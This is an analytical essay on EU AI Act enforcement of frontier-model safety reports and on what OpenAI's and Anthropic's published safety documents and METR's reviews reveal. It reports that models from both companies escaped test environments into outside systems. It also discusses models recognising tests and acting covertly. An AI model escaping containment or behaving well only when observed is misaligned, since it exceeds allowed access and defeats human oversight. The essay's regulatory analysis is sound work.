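A signatory must send its Model Report to the AI Office, but the Code does not require the Office to approve the report or even reply. The signatory can release the model without hearing back, whereas an offshore oil company has to wait for its regulator to accept its safety case. Officials who find a report unconvincing must rely on their powers under the AI Act. They will mostly use these powers after the model is released, because the report can arrive that same day.

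Under *Article 88* of the Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. The Commission's powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### How a case begins

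Most cases will probably start with informal talks between the AI Office and the developer. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the Office's first choice for assessing compliance. The Office held them throughout the first year of the rules and may use its formal powers when they are not enough. In a dialogue, a developer could explain why it trusts its hacking test and agree to improve that part of its report. This is quick, but officials cannot fine a company for being evasive in an informal meeting.

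Outsiders can also prompt the AI Office to open a case. According to the European Commission, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and alerts it to systemic risks. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who all helped lead the drafting of the Code.

Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission's rules for the panel, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of the members (31 of the 60) to issue an alert.

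The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the AI Board of member states, but it doesn't have to. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, so officials would find it awkward to ignore one. The alert goes to the AI Office, so a developer has nothing to refuse at this stage.

The panel's main handicap is that neither Article 90 nor the Code gives its members a right to see Model Reports. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission can decline, so an expert who would notice a bad argument may never read it. The panel is also new. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

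Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They might notice that a filter fails in practice, but they cannot check what the developer told the AI Office about it.

Employees may be better placed to help, because one of them may be the only person willing to reveal that a report plays down doubts raised inside the company. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which the Code's lead drafters had recommended.

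### Requests for information

Officials will probably use their power under Article 91 most. The Commission can request the documents that a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, without first suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer's lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

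A developer that refuses can face a fine for the refusal alone. Officials don't have to prove that its model is dangerous.

In the earlier hacking example, a company's filter blocked 970 of 1,000 attacks and its staff added a 13-point safety margin to the model's test score. Officials could ask for transcripts of the 30 attacks that got through, the calculations behind the 13 points, and the memo that executives read before they approved the release.

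A formal request could also make the Model Report more reliable. The Commission can fine developers for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but Article 91(4) links this penalty to formal requests. A developer that sent a misleading report under the Code could argue that nobody had requested it under the Act. The Office could remove this doubt with little effort by formally requesting the same document. The developer would then have to correct the report or risk a fine.

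Under Measure 10.1 of the Code, the AI Office should have records to request. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. The 10-year period does not expressly cover records of their key decisions, though, and a company may leave these scattered until the AI Office asks for them, with the reasons for a 13-point margin, for example, spread across several people's emails.

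Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only data they strictly need, secure it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. According to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, these protections cover information developers send under the safety chapter.

Without that protection, companies would have a good reason to write vaguer reports. But the protection also means that officials can show a doubtful argument only to experts who have promised to keep it secret.

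### Testing the model

If documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must consult the AI Board and have one of two reasons:

- it is assessing whether the developer complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

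The Commission can get much better access to a model than outside testers get before release. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, or for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand at least the access that the developer's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

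The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the officials' work, because a developer that could see the tests might prepare its model to pass them next time.

A developer can be fined for withholding access or documents. If the developer thinks the Commission's outside experts lack the required expertise or independence, it can object to them.

Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not rule this out, but a developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply to its unreleased model.

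### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer, where "necessary and appropriate", to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- add safeguards, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

This list omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Article 53 mainly covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 covers the representatives that foreign developers appoint in the EU. The Commission can therefore tell a company to fix its copyright policy without evaluating its model, but has to evaluate the model before it can ask for better safeguards against bioweapons.

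The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask a company to withdraw a model without evaluating it first, even though it would need an evaluation to ask for a better filter. A company would object that withdrawal is not "appropriate" unless officials have shown that a milder measure would fail. Courts would probably be sympathetic, since EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately. The Office would be wise to test the model first except in the most urgent cases.

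The Commission makes requests under Article 93, but it can fine a company that ignores one. It can also settle a case by agreement. If the company in the hacking example offered to make its filter block 99 per cent of attacks, the Commission could make that promise binding and declare that it had no further grounds to act. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promise or gave misleading information.

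The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if the evidence points at first sight to the company having broken the Act (a prima facie finding) and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The power to order interim measures is the closest the Commission comes to being able to stop a release, but it may be vulnerable in court. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in procedural details. A blocked company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the legislature never granted. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it restrict models and that the regulation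 only governs the timing. Disobeying an interim measure is also not on the list of grounds for fines, so the Commission would probably have to penalise the underlying breach instead.

### Hearings and fines

Article 94 gives developers procedural rights. According to its recital (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), these rights come from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on product safety checks. Under Article 18, authorities must give reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, they must first give the company at least 10 working days to respond.

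ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must find that it did one of four things:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
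- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions if they agree to keep it confidential. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

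The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from when it ended. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lists steps that restart this period, such as a request for information, but sets an outer limit of 10 years, not counting time spent in court. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a model's technical records for 10 years from its release. If a developer first neglects a risk three years after release, it could therefore delete those records while the Commission still had up to three years to fine it.

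For a successful model, the power to restrict or withdraw it is a stronger threat than a fine. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of yearly turnover equals about 11 days of sales, and a company might risk that to release a model a month before a rival. In the earlier example of a model that earned €200 million a month, the maximum fine would be €72 million if the model were the company's only product. Withdrawing the model would cost the company more than that in two weeks.

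The procedure takes time, however. Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases its model on 1 February 2027 and delivers a weak report the same day. A brisk investigation might go like this:

- 22 February: officials finish reading the report and send a formal request.
- 22 March: the company replies, but does not explain why its hacking test is a good guide to real attacks.
- 19 April: having consulted the AI Board and obtained access, officials begin testing.
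- 14 May: they complete 20 business days of tests, which raise serious concern.
- 31 May: the company has had its 10 working days to respond, and the Commission asks it to restrict the model.

By then, people would have used the model for four months, and it would have earned about €800 million. If the company had published the parameters, restricting the model would achieve little. The urgent procedure could be much faster, but officials would need evidence of a breach before they had tested anything.

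### Is a weak justification enough?

The AI Office can ask questions on the basis of a weak justification alone. It needs stronger grounds to test a model, and stronger grounds still to punish a company.

| Action | What the Commission must establish | Is a weak justification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | It needs the information to assess compliance | Yes |
| Test the model | The answers were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Usually, if the company fails to fill the gaps |
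| Ask for safeguards | An evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern | No |
| Ask for restriction or withdrawal | The step is necessary and appropriate | Doubtful |
| Order urgent interim measures | An apparent breach and a risk of serious damage | No |
| Fine the company for its handling of risk | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | Only if it reveals such a breach |

The duty to justify comes from the Code, and the Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code. It would have to show that the company had breached Article 55, for example by failing to assess or mitigate a systemic risk.

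A weak justification could support that charge. Suppose the company in the hacking example never considered whether its test resembled real attacks. Its justification would be weak because its assessment was weak, and the Commission could argue that the company had not properly assessed the risk of cyberattacks. But if its staff had studied the question for two months and a hurried manager had cut their findings from the report, the company would have breached Measure 7.2 of the Code while doing what Article 55 requires.

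Officials could not tell these companies apart by reading the report, so they should start by requesting the underlying analysis. A company that had done the analysis could send it within days. One that hadn't would have to admit that, invent an analysis and risk a fine for misleading officials, or quickly do the analysis it had skipped, which would still make the model safer.

The hardest case is a company that assessed its risks carefully but set its own limits too loosely. Because Article 55 sets no limit, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to "mitigate" a risk the company considered acceptable, probably by pointing to better practice elsewhere in the industry. The Commission could win if the limit were extremely loose, but it would struggle over a filter that blocks 90 per cent of attacks when officials would have preferred 95.

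### Signatories and non-signatories

The same powers apply to companies that have not signed the Code, but officials start with less information. Signatories submit their reports without being asked. A non-signatory has to notify the Commission that its model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but officials may have to formally request its reasoning.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that companies that haven't signed the Code compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. These companies should also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that didn't sign because it wanted to avoid paperwork may therefore have to produce a similar amount, on a timetable that officials choose.

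Signing has a smaller benefit when the Commission sets a fine, because Article 101 requires it to take commitments in a code of practice into account. But signing also gives officials a detailed list of commitments to compare with the signatory's conduct. A signatory that breaks one can no longer rely on the Code for that point and has to show that it met Article 55 in some other way.

Release dates matter too, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. In July 2025, the lead drafters of the Code gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. It would be hard for the Commission to fine their developers in 2026 for not having finished risk assessments of those models. The exception becomes less important as newer models replace them, although officials may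 have to decide when a heavily updated model counts as a new one.

### The first requests

The Commission used these powers for the first time on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that the AI Office sent them a document titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple" request without being fined. The AI Act has no such exception, so a developer that declined because of the title could be fined.

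Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU's requests to AI developers concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

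A good Model Report should already describe a developer's security and its use of outside evaluators. The Commission has not explained why it asked about these again. Officials may have found the reports too vague or wanted answers that carried a penalty if false. They also had to question companies that don't write Model Reports.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

Recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the question about secure environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

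On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin, they had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

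The Commission can request information, test models and ask for restrictions without opening formal proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, it can impose a fine through formal proceedings, which can also end with a decision to close the case.

The inquiries give some indication of how quickly the AI Office works. Officials were still reading the replies about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, even though both companies are among the world's best-known AI developers and their incidents made international news. A doubtful paragraph in an unpublished Model Report would attract far less attention.

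### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act did not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before their developers place them on the market. Lawyers quoted in October said that this exclusion covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Virkkunen, however, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

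Lawmakers wrote the exclusion so that a laboratory would not need a compliance department before it could run an experiment. If every failed test could lead to a fine, developers might run fewer dangerous tests or describe the results less openly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research before release, which suggests the same purpose.

But other parts of the Act cover the period before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training. Exempting everything before release would leave these provisions with little effect.

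People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view, the Commission would penalise the companies for not considering what their models might do if the test environment failed, rather than for running a test.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test came under this exception when a model entered another organisation's systems. That argument is weak, because the phrase normally describes a trial that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company appears to have intended its model to leave the laboratory.

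Incident reporting provides some further evidence. OpenAI told the AI Office about its incident, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required it to. OpenAI can still argue that the exemption applies, because under the Code's recitals a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch, the second of whom sits on the scientific panel, also warn that developers may not have to report future incidents.

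The exclusion covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a test of a model already on sale. The argument for applying it would be strongest for an experimental model that the company never meant to release.

The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by looking at each company's released models instead. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report. Officials could ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reconsidered their loss-of-control assessments for models that people in the EU were already using. Article 55 plainly covers those models, wherever the incident took place.

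If the companies' reading of the exemption prevails, the AI Office will mostly learn about dangerous tests from reports submitted at release. If the Commission's reading prevails, developers will have to assess the risks of testing a model while it is still in the laboratory, and officials could ask for that assessment months before a Model Report is due.

### Enough people to read the reports?

When they published the Code, its lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that in June 2026 the safety unit had just over 40 people and the AI Office as a whole had more than 140. These figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity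 to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Forty people should be enough to read the reports. The earlier upper estimate was 60 new Model Reports a year. If three people each spent 15 working days on every report, that would take 2,700 working days. Forty people working 220 days a year have 8,800 working days, so reading would use a little under a third of their time.

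Testing takes more work. Suppose each evaluation needs five people for 60 working days, or 300 days of work. If the unit could spend another third of its time on testing, it could evaluate about 10 models a year. The remaining third would have to cover everything else, including incident reports, Frameworks, guidance and investigations such as those into OpenAI and Anthropic. The 60 extra people the drafters asked for would add 13,200 working days a year, enough for 44 more evaluations.

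The drafters also worried about the quality of the AI Office's staff. They pointed to the UK AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It approached candidates directly, paid them far more than the usual government salary and hired them quickly. The drafters warned that many of the best people would go there if the Commission kept its normal recruitment procedures. They also found that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments, because its staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

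The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing, and it can pay outside experts to evaluate models. But when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers hire from the same small pool of experts to test their models before release, so the people best qualified to check a Model Report may recently have worked for the company that wrote it.

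## What do developers' published documents show?

Developers send Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can read only what companies choose to publish. In 2026, OpenAI published a summary of its Framework that it wrote partly for the Code, and Anthropic published two long risk reports under its own policy. None of these documents is a Model Report or a summary of one.

### When a developer has to publish

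Measure 10.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

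A summary of a Model Report can also leave out the justification, the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. In the earlier hacking example, the company could announce that it had tested the model for cyber offence, found the risk acceptable and installed a filter. It would not have to disclose its 13-point margin, so outsiders would not know to object to the margin.

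A developer can argue that publication is hardly ever "necessary", since the AI Office already has the full report. The best reply is that the Office has few staff and outside researchers sometimes know more about a particular test, but this only shows that publication is useful, which is a lower standard than "necessary". If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it judged a summary unnecessary, relied on the exemption or ignored the measure.

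### What companies have published

Before the Code was final, researchers could only look for precedents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared each safety measure in the third draft with passages from the safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This was useful evidence that the drafters were not asking for the impossible, but it did not test compliance, because the companies had written those documents for other purposes.

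The drafters then rewrote the measures, and companies replaced many of the documents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared newer frameworks with the final Code. Google DeepMind's dated from that September and xAI's from August, both after the Code came out. But a company's general safety policy may not be the Framework it sends to the AI Office, even if passages in it match the Code.

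OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The document is also OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI would therefore have had to publish something like it anyway, so the release is not evidence that OpenAI considers publication "necessary" under Measure 10.2.

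OpenAI states that it records its results for individual models in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, who worked on the Stelling study, described Model Reports as basically system cards that go to the AI Office. This description fits the test results and safeguards, which make up most of a Model Report, but leaves out the justification, which a company can omit from a system card altogether.

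Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and for its voluntary policy. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is for complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which could include the Code. Its voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires it to publish periodic Risk Reports. The August 2026 Risk Report comes under that policy, so Anthropic did not write it for the Code. The report is good evidence of how Anthropic argues publicly about risk, but no evidence of what it told the AI Office.

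### Five questions for three documents

The table compares three documents on the same questions: OpenAI's framework, OpenAI's July account of how its practices align with the Code (*Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, 2026), and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The answers describe only the published texts.

| Question | OpenAI: framework, May | OpenAI: account, July | Anthropic: Risk Report, August |
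|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer state that risk is acceptable? | As a condition for release, not as a finding about any model | No | It rates the risk, for example as low for automated research |
| By what criterion? | Three capability tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation | None; it refers readers to its frameworks | Thresholds in its own policy |
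| With what safety margin? | It may treat a threshold as crossed if it cannot rule that out; no figures | None | No heading for a margin in the misalignment section, but a list of limitations |
| On what evidence? | Kinds of test, without results | It refers readers to system cards | Assessments of its models, experience with earlier ones and tests of its monitoring |
| When would the conclusion fail? | It promises to record the conditions for each model | Not stated | Four doubts about misalignment, any of which might already be true |

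OpenAI published the July account two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It covers testing, outside experts, labels for AI-generated content and a programme that gives legitimate defenders access to advanced cyber models. It contains no argument that any particular model is safe enough, so outsiders have no such argument to check. This does not breach the Code, because the account is a policy statement.

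### What a reader can find in OpenAI's framework

The framework is much more informative. OpenAI places a model in its second cyber tier if it gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way a model can qualify for the third tier is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Someone who thinks a particular OpenAI model can already do this can use the definition to argue their case.

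OpenAI has published which capabilities concern it, but not what it requires at each tier. It says that it tailors safeguards to a model's capabilities and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It does not say publicly how well a filter must work before the risk from a second-tier model becomes acceptable.

OpenAI's approach to the safety margin is sensible for risks that are hard to measure. The company treats the best result its testers have got from a model as a minimum, because users may find ways to get more. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In the hacking example, OpenAI would have to show that the model was below 60, rather than wait for proof that it was above. How cautious this is depends on what OpenAI accepts as ruling out that a model has passed a threshold, which it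 describes as a "holistic judgment".

In some places, OpenAI also promises less than the Code requires. The most serious gap is on harmful manipulation. Measure 3.4 requires estimates of the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI writes that it currently makes these estimates for the other three specified risks but is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. Its section on manipulation also contains no tiers, although Measure 4.1 requires them.

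OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than tests before release. It may be right, since an influence campaign depends on what thousands of accounts do over weeks, and laboratory tests show little of that. METR's template also leaves companies to define this tier, so other companies face the same difficulty. But the Code has no exception for risks that are hard to estimate. The full Framework may contain a tier that the summary omits. It is harder to explain the missing estimates as an omission from the summary, because OpenAI was describing its practice as of May.

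The rules for six-monthly updates also differ. Under the Code, a developer can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed, so OpenAI could skip the update if a model began to deceive users more often without becoming more capable. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think the report's justification had been undermined, so the gap matters most for gradual changes that nobody has noticed.

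OpenAI's wording on outside experts is also looser than the Code's. OpenAI "may" seek their input, including from independent evaluators, whereas Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing unless an exemption applies. These differences don't show what OpenAI does in practice, but they give the AI Office a short list of things to ask about, which any member of the public could have compiled.

### Anthropic's numbered claims

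Anthropic's Risk Report is 186 pages long and looks much more like a safety case. In the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), Anthropic builds its argument from eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. The Code does not expressly require this step, but a developer that skips it can support every claim it makes and still miss a danger.

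Anthropic also attaches a likelihood to most claims. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious and general fault that nobody has detected, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a fault is unlikely;
- experiments in which staff deliberately designed harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely;
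- the training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced one;
- the company's assessment of the models' alignment makes one unlikely.

Each line of evidence is weaker than the conclusion, which is reasonable if the lines are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic starts at even odds that the model has such a fault, and that each line is three times as likely to turn out well if the model doesn't have the fault as if it does. Four independent lines would change the odds to 81 to 1 against a fault, which leaves a 1.2 per cent chance of one. If all four depended on the same assumption, they would count as one line, and the chance would be 25 per cent.

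Anthropic sets out the lines of evidence separately, so a reader can ask how much they overlap. One reason for concern is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among its limitations. Models that behaved well only when they noticed a test could distort both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models.

The other limitations are that models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow, and that some faults may show up only in particular contexts. Most of these defeaters could already be true, so Anthropic is reporting doubts that Measure 7.2 of the Code does not clearly require it to report.

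Unlike a Model Report, the Risk Report also covers unreleased models, including one that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". But Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, points out in his review *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Risk Report leaves out cyber risk, which the Code requires every signatory to assess. Anthropic is free to do this because the report is voluntary, so a reader who treated it as a Model Report would wrongly conclude that the company had skipped a required assessment.

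Comparing successive Risk Reports also takes some care. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and it disclosed both changes in the introduction to the August report. If a verdict differs between the two reports, the reader has to work out whether the models or the threshold changed.

### What METR found behind the public text

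METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. It first reviewed the February report's section on the risk of AI taking over the work of developing AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The reviewers also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

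Both criticisms concern the reasoning, so a reader could make them without seeing secret data. They also had an effect while the report could still be revised. METR published one review of the April version and another that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

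METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI.

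Anthropic's public sentence was accurate if its central estimate was right, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97, though a reader would be much more worried by 1.97. Adding a safety margin of just 2 per cent would have taken 1.97 past the threshold, and no outsider could have worked this out from the public version.

METR could not determine the true figure either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's complaint about the August report is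 therefore best understood as an objection that it left out this uncertainty, and does not show that Anthropic's number was wrong.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview researchers from August to October, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But because of the redactions, outsiders who doubt METR's judgement cannot repeat its analysis.

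The terms of such reviews vary too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. A company with a veto could still discourage a reviewer from writing anything too damaging.

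Even a heavily redacted review was useful to people who had not worked on it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra compared the published review with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Even a reviewer who reads the private version of a report can't detect some failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. A reader can judge whether a filter is good enough from a description of how it works, but can't learn that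 it was off for one group of users unless someone inspects the company's systems or its staff disclose it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but outsiders who rely on published reports need every company to be as candid.

The AI Office has one advantage over the public, because a developer may not redact a Model Report to protect trade secrets. Officials should therefore see an estimate of 1.97 if the developer includes it, but they would have to request the underlying figures if the report contains only "less than two".

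### What a fuller summary could look like

Companies that want to publish more can start with METR's example Framework, which anyone can copy because METR gave up its copyright. It is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and includes sample wording and blanks for companies to fill in. The first version followed the third draft of the Code, and METR revised it in August 2025 to follow the final text. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code. It also contains no findings about any real model, since it is a template for a Framework.

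Its cyber tiers, which begin at eight and 40 hours of expert work, still show how little a company would need to add. A developer could use them to answer all five questions in a short public summary. This one is invented:

- **Conclusion:** the risk of large-scale cyberattacks is acceptable while people use the model only through our own servers.
- **Criterion:** the model must stay below the 40-hour tier. Because it has passed the eight-hour tier, our filter must also block at least 90 per cent of skilled attackers' attempts.
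- **Margin:** the model succeeds half the time at challenges that take an expert 14 hours. We double this to 28 hours to allow for better tools and later improvements. We subtract six percentage points from the filter's measured block rate.
- **Evidence:** our staff and an independent evaluator tested the model, and the filter blocked 970 of 1,000 attempts.
- **Failure conditions:** we will reopen the decision if the measured figure reaches 20 hours, if the filter's measured block rate falls below 96 per cent, or if someone steals the model's parameters.

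An attacker would not learn from the summary how to get past the filter, and a rival would learn little about how the company trained its model. A company that considered the exact block rate too sensitive could remove it and keep the rest. The summary does not explain why the challenges resemble real attacks, so it would not replace the full justification.

It would, however, let an outsider find a mistake. A researcher who had tripled a similar model's result by giving it better tools could point out that doubling the 14 hours was not enough, because tripling it gives 42 hours, which is past the company's limit.
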